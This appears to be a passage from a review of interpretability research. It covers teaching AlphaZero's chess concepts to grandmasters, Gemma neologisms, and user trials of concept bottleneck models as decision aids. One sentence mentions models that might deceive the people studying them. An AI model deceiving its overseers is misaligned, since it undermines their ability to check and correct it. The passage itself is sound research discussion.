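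Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, draw human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) as two overlapping circles. The overlap can be large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations of a program that taught itself chess without seeing a human game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim are more interested in the machine concepts outside H. Their example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say the general idea behind the move is still not understood.

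### Finding a concept nobody has named

Chess is a convenient place to look for such concepts because programs have long been stronger than people, and records of human games show much of what people already know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

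AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In each position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept often lies behind the choice, and that it corresponds to a direction in the numbers at one layer of the network. They look for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

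Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's list of numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of a rejected one. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of v to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. Over two moves they are (3, 1, 5) and (4, 2, 5) in the chosen line, and (2, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 5) in the rejected line. The vector (1, 0, 0) picks out the first number, which is 3 and then 4 in the chosen line but stays at 2 in the rejected line, so the vector is a candidate concept. A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequality, so a working version has to exclude it. The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. They also compare the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off at different moves, because too many vectors satisfy a single comparison.

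To find concepts AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. They focused on two layers in which AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games did. In one layer, describing positions from AlphaZero's games took 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games.

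### Filtering for what is teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues first collected examples of each concept, which were positions where the vector again separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They then checked whether another program could learn the concept from these examples.

The student was the latest saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. It could play chess but mostly missed these moves. The researchers trained it to copy the finished program's move probabilities on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on the concept examples improved its play considerably more, even in random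 positions. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The novelty filter kept concepts that were easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. Suppose the concept is the vector (3, 4), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The best approximation from human games is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. The best approximation from AlphaZero's games is (0, 4), with a squared error of 9, so the novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

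"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers ran the human games through AlphaZero's network, so the score depends on the patterns those games produce there. An idea that grandmasters know but avoid in tournaments as too risky could therefore pass as new.

### What four grandmasters learned

The four participants were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players studied the same ones. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

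| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16. Altogether the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the average less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

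In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move that weakened the shelter of Black's king, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that normally loses. The sacrifice would have failed if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

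Even without a control group, the study shows that world-class players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its solutions. It cannot show that learning the concepts was the reason. By the last stage, each player had seen at least a dozen positions chosen partly because strong play in them was hard to find, so distrusting the obvious move might have been enough to raise their scores. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that such experienced players always look for hidden ideas and are therefore less easily influenced. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule the effect out, especially for a player who began with no correct answers.

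The researchers had controlled for general learning by training the student on random positions, and they could have done something similar with people without recruiting more world champions. Each player could also have tried puzzles for concepts they hadn't studied, before and after the lesson. If those scores had risen just as much, the concepts would not have explained the gain. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) made this kind of comparison with easier material. It taught people to tell bird species apart and compared how well they learned from different explanation methods.

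### The student as a stand-in for the grandmaster

The filters amount to a model of the receiver, in which the human games represent what a grandmaster already knows and the student network represents what a grandmaster could learn. As in Bayesian Teaching, the selection of lessons depends on how closely this model resembles the real learner.

The student's learning only partly resembles a grandmaster's. The student adjusted its parameters over many passes through the examples, while a grandmaster saw each solution briefly and could reason about why it worked. A grandmaster also has to overcome principles learned over decades, such as not giving up a queen for two lesser pieces. The filter could therefore accept concepts that people can't absorb from a few examples and reject others that a coach could explain in a sentence.

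The experiment tested only the accepted concepts, and players improved on eight of 13. To find out how many useful concepts the filter discards, researchers would have to teach people some that the student failed to learn.

### Learning from AI outside the laboratory

Go players have been studying with programs for years, so their games provide much more data, though with less control. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "strategic tension", which is high when the fates of many groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another, so a single move can affect several of them. To estimate these dependencies, they placed extra stones at random and recorded how this changed a Go program's predictions of who would control each area.

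Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory. It has since settled at a higher level than before, close to that of a strong program playing itself. This suggests professionals have adopted a style of play that programs share. But the rise began eight years before a program beat a top professional, so AlphaGo can't account for all of it.

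The players may also have copied the style without acquiring the concepts behind it. Human error rates climbed through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulated, while a mixed group of programs seemed to keep low error rates. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to play more complex positions but still find them harder to handle.

### Words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach concepts without describing them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that in other fields people will need new words. A word such as "house" saves a long description and combines with others, as in "houseboat". People are also less likely to assume that a new word has a familiar meaning. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". A made-up name would have reminded readers that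 the unit might differ from human ideas of sentiment.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long enough description in existing words may be able to convey any concept, but say it could be too cumbersome to use. Their claim is therefore weaker than the title of their paper suggests. New words would make machine concepts easier to discuss, but people might be able to understand the concepts without them.

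A language model converts every word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To create a new word, they adjust only its embedding until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of response. The rest of the model stays the same, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

Most of their examples taught a human concept to a machine. When the model Gemma was asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Adding a new word for "diverse" made the guesses much more varied. Another new word was meant to teach people a concept of Gemma's, namely what it counts as a good response. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Asking for an extremely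 "good" answer produced effusive writing, and asking for an extremely "not good" one produced a refusal. A user might learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low scores, although the average difference was small (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5).

### Asking a model what a new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain words it had learned this way. They trained one word for each of seven concepts, such as flattery or wrong answers, using 2,100 examples per word. They then asked Gemma for synonyms and asked it twelve questions about each word. A stronger model, Gemini, condensed the answers to these questions into a description.

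To check an explanation, they used what they call plug-in evaluation: they replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured whether Gemma's behaviour changed in the same way. The score is how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples the replacement closes, as a percentage. For example, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. A replacement that brought Gemma down to 15.8 sentences would score (42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2), or 65%.

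| Concept | New word | Description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions worked nearly as well as the words. Each concept had started as an English instruction to another model, so a good English description was bound to exist, which makes the result less surprising. Gemini may also have worked out some concepts from the style of Gemma's interview answers rather than their content.

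Success in this test doesn't mean that a person would understand the explanation. In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym of the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response to 15.8 sentences and also shortened a Gemini model's responses, although the synonym had looked like a mistake. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Conversely, "lengthy" would tell a person exactly what the word for long answers meant, but it closed only 13% of the gap.

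A test with people would show them the description and ask which of two responses Gemma produced with the new word in its prompt. Plug-in evaluation is still useful for rejecting descriptions that have no effect on the model. It is unclear how often it would reject descriptions of harder concepts, since *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has yet established when models can describe what they have learned.

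Another word came closer to a concept that people lack. It stood for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the trained word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. A user could therefore usually get this quality by asking for it, without knowing what it consists of. This control is valuable, but the user still couldn't anticipate what a response would look like.

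Conversation might help people take that further step. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model act as a teacher, using what it infers about the user to improve the user's understanding of the model. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be difficult to evaluate because the user's replies become part of the method. They also consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might be deceptive.

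### Whether teacher and learner share the concept

A person taught this way may have learned something close to the machine's concept but not identical to it, because any set of examples fits more than one idea. In the chess study, even the researchers could not state exactly what united the puzzles for a concept, and they warned that their own descriptions might not capture it. Without an agreed definition, researchers have nothing to compare the learner's version with directly.

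Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that a word succeeds if people can use it to communicate something useful. For example, suppose Gemma's sense of "good" matches a person's except that it favours long answers. The person can ask for answers that are "good" but short, and see whether they are satisfactory. Kim had argued similarly in a 2022 keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, that a shared language with AI would be imperfect, as every language is, but still useful.

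Prediction is a stricter test than usefulness, and more test cases make small differences easier to detect. Suppose a learner's version of a concept agrees with the machine's in 90% of cases. The learner's chance of getting every random test case right is 66% with four cases, 12% with 20 and about 0.5% with 50. Four puzzles per concept, as in the chess study, could therefore reveal a large misunderstanding but not a moderate one. More tests would reduce uncertainty only about the kinds of case they covered. A learner might agree with the machine in the opening of a game and then misapply the concept in the endgame.

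The same idea can test an explanation before anyone learns from it. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) checks whether the ideas cited for an engine's move also hold in continuations the explainer has not seen. The explanations of eight language models often relied on surface details of the position that did not carry over, so a student who memorised such an explanation would have learned very little about the engine.

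### Definitions that require a match

Concept alignment, as Marconato and colleagues define it, requires every machine concept in an explanation to correspond to one the person already has. A concept the person lacks therefore fails, however regular it is and however quickly they could learn it. Developers who aimed only for alignment would have to leave out the concepts from which people could learn most.

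The definition can still work if researchers treat H as the person's vocabulary at a particular time. A chess concept that is unaligned with a grandmaster's vocabulary might become aligned with it after a week of lessons. Measuring this would require the grandmaster's own judgements before and after the lessons, since labels in a dataset can't show what one person has learned. Barbiero and colleagues' theory would need a similar change, because it also treats the user's vocabulary as fixed.

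If H can grow through unlimited teaching, almost any regular pattern could become part of someone's vocabulary, and almost any model would count as interpretable. A useful definition of interpretability therefore has to state how much teaching it allows, such as a dozen worked examples or an hour of practice, and how well the person must then predict new cases.

The right limit on teaching new concepts depends on who receives the explanation. A patient who will read a single explanation has little reason to study a new concept, so it makes sense to treat the patient's vocabulary as nearly fixed. A radiologist who works with the same model every day could use an hour to learn one of its concepts, or to correct the model's concepts to fit her own. Testing how well she predicts the model after each would show which was the better use of her time.

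## Experiments on making decisions with concept explanations

A radiologist who learns or corrects a model's concepts presumably wants to grade knees more accurately. Some experiments therefore measure whether concept explanations improve people's decisions. Whether they do depends partly on how much explanation a person can work through, which researchers had measured earlier with simpler tasks.

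### The cost of a new concept

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how different kinds of complexity slow people down. Participants followed rules that an AI had supposedly learned about aliens, a subject nobody knew about beforehand. One version was about the aliens' meals and the other about their medicines. For example, one rule might be that an alien wants fruit or grains if it is sleepy and snow is falling. Participants used the rules to predict the AI's recommendation, check a recommendation, or judge whether changing one fact would alter the result.

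Some explanations named a condition such as "sleepy and snowing" and used the name as a new concept in later rules. Others wrote the condition out in full each time. The researchers recruited 900 online workers and analysed the responses of the 367 who met their standards, mainly by passing practice questions.

| Change to the explanation | Extra time, meals | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
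| One more concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more option in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either version. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed, so people took longer instead of making more mistakes.

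The comparison between concepts and repetition is uneven because participants needed every concept in an explanation to reach the answer. More concepts therefore meant more steps of reasoning, whereas repeating a condition mostly gave participants more text to search. A user of a concept bottleneck can skip these steps if she accepts its scores, but checking them takes similar work.

Lage and colleagues had expected names to make the rules faster to use. They suggest that the separate definitions made the explanations harder to scan. Each question also concerned a different alien, so participants had little chance to get used to a new term. The result shows that new terms slow people down at first, but not whether they eventually help someone who uses them every day.

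### How many concepts people can check

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how well people identify concepts in photographs. They divided 125 online workers into groups that saw either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or example photographs with no concepts listed. The concept groups ticked every concept they could see, such as "bed" or "lamp". A program used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four types of scene, and participants then chose the type they thought the model had predicted.

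| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 seconds | 27.5 seconds | 46.2 seconds | 11.6 seconds |
| Concepts in the photograph that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's answer predicted | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

With 32 concepts, people spent about 1.4 seconds on each, compared with 2.2 seconds when there were eight, and they missed more of them.

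For the concept groups, the prediction scores are based on the scene that scored highest from a participant's ticks, which may differ from the scene the participant chose. The researchers also used only photographs for which perfect ticking would produce the model's answer. These scores therefore mostly measure how well people recognised the concepts, and they are only roughly comparable with guesses based on example photographs. The gap of less than five points is also small, given that individual scores typically varied by 22 to 30 points around each average.

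Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This exact limit is based mainly on preferences. When people could choose explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Recognition was worse with 16 concepts than with 8, and no group worked with more than 32. Still, all these numbers are far below the 112 attributes usually used in concept bottleneck models for birds.

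The study also examined how easily a model can learn each concept. On a scale where 100% is perfect, a simple classifier had a median score of 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species. For scenes, "bathroom" scored 43% and "bathtub" 11%. The researchers argue that a model is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by detecting a bathtub if bathtubs are harder for it to recognise. This is suggestive, but combining weak clues can produce a more accurate answer than any one of them gives. For example, a majority vote of five independent clues that are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time. The more immediate problem for someone reading the explanation is that the values given for hard-to-learn concepts will often be wrong.

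An explanation also depends on the set of labelled photographs used to produce it. For the same model, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one set, but were "plaything" and "road" with another. Reading the second explanation more carefully would not make it more useful.

### A trial with four levels of support

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of concept bottlenecks as decision aids, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They limited their models to six concepts, citing the results on overload. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified bird photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows.

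Each person judged ten items without feedback and had one of four levels of support. One group had no help, and another saw only the model's answer. A third group also saw six boxes, coloured blue for concepts the model had detected and grey for the rest. The last group could also click a box to switch its concept on or off, which updated the model's answer. The model was always wrong on two of the ten items, so anyone who copied it would score 80%.

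| | No support | Answer only | Answer and fixed concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from one another. For birds, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, while the group with only the model's answer did not. However, a direct comparison found no significant difference between having concepts and having only the answer, so these results do not show that concepts helped more than answers alone. All the groups with support also ended up close to the 80% they could have got by copying.

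The trial by Bogani and colleagues may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Its differences were two to four percentage points, about as large as the benefit in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. In that study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy, which gives both diagnoses equal weight, by 2.8 points over AI without explanations.

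Even if the concept groups had done clearly better in the bird task, their instructions could have been the reason. Everyone studied three example photographs of each species, but the concept groups' instructions also listed the six features and the species each one indicated. This list could have helped participants even if they ignored what the model detected. A group given the list but no AI would show how much of any improvement came from the list.

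Concepts may matter most when the model is wrong. On the emails that the model misclassified, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. This is the trial's best evidence that concepts help people resist bad advice, because people were randomly assigned to the groups. The evidence is still slight. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), each person saw only two such emails, and the group with editable concepts had no significant advantage.

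This result did not recur in the bird task, where support helped mainly on photographs that the model classified correctly. On those photographs, accuracy was 74% without help, 85% with the answer alone, and 89–90% with concepts.

Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9% in the email study. Of the 196 who failed these checks, 130 were in the group without support. This imbalance makes the groups harder to compare. The exclusions probably made the group without support more attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller.

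### The people who edited concepts

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never edited any (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). Without them, the group's accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). This result supports the paper's conclusion that interaction can make concept bottlenecks more useful than opaque AI.

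The participants who clicked may have been more motivated, and in that case would have done better anyway. The group that saw only answers had nothing to click, so the researchers could not remove its less motivated members in the same way.

Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because leaving out the people who never edited did not improve accuracy by a similar amount in the email study. But their supplementary tables show that it improved accuracy in both tasks. The group's odds of a correct answer, relative to unaided participants, rose from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds. This weakens their reply, because one would expect accuracy to improve in both tasks if the people who edited were more careful.

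A fairer test of editing compares the groups with fixed and editable concepts, which saw the same information. Their scores were equal for emails, and the group with editable concepts scored one point higher for birds. Even if that point came entirely from the two-thirds who used the buttons, editing would have improved their accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

People were more likely to change a concept value when it was wrong, but they left most of the wrong values unchanged. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the values that disagreed with the correct labels and 5% of those that agreed. In the email study, they changed 22% and 9%. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they had edited at least one concept and 79% when they had not. For emails, the difference was not significant (82% against 83%).

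One reason may be that participants who corrected the bird model's concept values could safely copy its updated answer, since the model identified the species in all 59 test photographs when given the correct values. The email model was right 93% of the time with correct values, but people's judgments of those values first had to match the labels.

### "Time pressure" and "striped chest"

That agreement was harder to reach for emails. One reader may count a request for a reply by Friday as "time pressure" and another may see it as ordinary office business, whereas both can see whether a bird has a "striped chest". Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the study's items and agreed on 90% of the labels for birds and 74% for emails. Someone who edits "time pressure" to fit their own judgement may therefore move it away from the meaning the model learned.

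Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are most likely to help when the concepts are easy to identify and people find the task difficult. Both conditions are plausible, but the trial can't separate their effects, because the email task was familiar and used subjective concepts, while the bird task was unfamiliar and used visible ones. At least one more study, perhaps with visible concepts in a familiar task, would be needed to tell which matters. The better resistance to wrong answers in the email study also doesn't fit their conclusion.

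Even when a feature is visible, a person may take its name to mean something other than what the model learned to detect. The researchers renamed several bird concepts to make them clearer, but the model had learned "crested head" from labels for a brown crown, and "warm-coloured eyebrow" from labels for a buff nape (the back of the neck). The instructions defined a crest as a small tuft of feathers, so a participant who saw no tuft might have switched off "crested head" even though the model had correctly detected a brown crown.

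The concept groups did better than the unaided group despite these mismatches. Switching on any feature listed for the Savannah sparrow would move the model towards that answer, whatever the feature was called. The task rewarded people for reaching the right species, which they could do even when the names misdescribed what the model had learned.

### Confidence and trust

Support had no significant effect on people's confidence in their email decisions. In their bird decisions, people with editable concepts were more confident than those without help. Their median confidence was 4, compared with 3, on a scale from 0 to 6. No other pair of groups differed significantly.

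Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the kinds of support in either study. After the researchers excluded people who never edited, answers to one of the eight trust questions differed in both studies. People who edited were less inclined than those who saw only the model's answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Seeing the model's mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it, or people who already doubted it may have been more likely to edit.

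In a further analysis of the birds that the model had classified correctly, people who could not edit the concepts tended to reject more of the model's answers as the number of wrongly detected concepts rose, while people who could edit them showed no such tendency. The difference between the two trends was just significant (p = 0.042), although neither trend was significant by itself. If the effect is real, showing people a model's concepts can lead them to reject a correct answer, and letting them correct the concepts can prevent this.

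Other experiments have found that explanations raise confidence. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) reported this for skin cancer diagnoses in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. But confidence can rise without decisions improving. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was not about learned concepts. Their accuracy rose after they saw the answer and levelled off when the explanation appeared, whereas their confidence rose only with the explanation.

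### Smaller trials with games and skin images

Two earlier studies had more encouraging results for concept explanations, though most of their groups had only 13 to 15 people. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) used concepts to explain how an expert program played two games. In Connect 4, where players try to line up four tokens, an explanation might recommend a column because it gives control of the centre and creates a row of three. Participants played three games alone, watched the program with or without explanations, then played three more.

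In Connect 4, concept explanations improved people's scores more than watching without explanations, being told the move, or seeing the numerical values of possible moves. In Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft, people improved significantly more with concept explanations only when the researchers both removed less urgent concepts and merged repeated instructions, so that several steps became one piece of advice about reducing tilt. This fits the evidence that extra concepts take time to process, since the game leaves little time to read.

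Bogani and colleagues point out that this design tests teaching more than decision support, because people played the final games without help. Participants could also have raised their scores without winning more games, by learning what earned points. A player's score was the average reward per move, and the reward functions gave credit for the things named in the explanations. In Connect 4, the researchers had assigned a value to each concept.

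*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* tested concept bottleneck models by giving people a model's advice while they made decisions. In one study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with suggestions from one of two models. With the more accurate model, people who saw no explanation chose the best move 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for those who saw its concepts. With the less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Editing the concepts brought no further significant improvement.

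The Blackjack players agreed with the model more often on moves where they had edited a concept (86.7% against 77.1%), which the researchers took as a sign of greater trust. But the researchers counted a move as agreement if it matched any answer the model gave, before or after the edits. A player who moved the sliders until the model recommended what they already wanted to do would therefore have counted as agreeing with it.

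The other study involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who each classified ten skin images as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. Seven of the experts edited concepts. They made 93 changes, and only 14 altered the model's answer. About half of the changes looked like corrections. The rest seemed to be tests of how the model would respond, as were most of the edits in Blackjack.

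On images where the experts edited nothing, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, above its accuracy of 70%. On images where they did edit, they agreed with its original answer 65.6% of the time. The paper suggests that editing helped them trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted, but it is just as likely that they edited because they already doubted the answer. An agreement rate near 70% also doesn't mean that the experts agreed with the answers that were correct. Their own accuracy was about 78% whether or not they edited, and the experiment had no unaided group to show whether the model helped them.

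Small samples are common in this area. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several studies linked concept-based explanations to better decisions or more favourable opinions, but the reviewers considered the evidence as a whole methodologically fragile. They rated a study as having a low risk of bias only if it included at least 20 clinicians.

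Editing has worked better where users know the concepts better than the model does. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* describes an earlier system that recommended documents based on concepts in a user's profile. When users edited these concepts, the recommendations became 20–47% more accurate. Users know their own interests, but someone new to sparrows may be no better than the model at judging whether a chest is striped.

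### Better decisions without better understanding

Improved accuracy shows that some part of the support helped, but people can decide better without understanding the model. Someone who would classify 73% of the sparrows correctly alone can reach 80% by copying all of the model's answers. Another person may use the list of features as a field guide and ignore the model. Another may correct "striped chest" because the stripes are obvious, then copy the model's new answer without knowing how much the stripes affected it. Leakage, benign or otherwise, could also improve the model's answers, and so improve the decisions of people who follow them.

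People can also understand a model without making better decisions. A dermatologist could know which harmless growths a model mistakes for melanoma and predict its answer for every image. If she already recognises these growths herself, her diagnoses will be the same with or without the model. If an experiment measured only her accuracy, the explanation would appear to have failed.

Decisions on items that the model gets wrong are more informative, because people can't get these right by copying the model's answer. But a correct decision can still come from knowledge of the subject rather than knowledge of the model. A person who rejects the model's wrong answer about an email may have noticed a flaw in the model's concepts, or may just be able to recognize a fraudulent email.

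Forward simulation would test understanding more directly, and the buttons in the trial by Bogani and colleagues would make it easy to add. Before each click, participants could predict whether switching off "striped chest" would change the model's choice of species. However, the boxes were only blue or grey and did not show how strongly the model had detected each concept, which also affected its first answer. As the instructions acknowledged, two birds with identical boxes could therefore get different answers, so even a participant who understood every concept on the screen could not always have predicted the model's answer.
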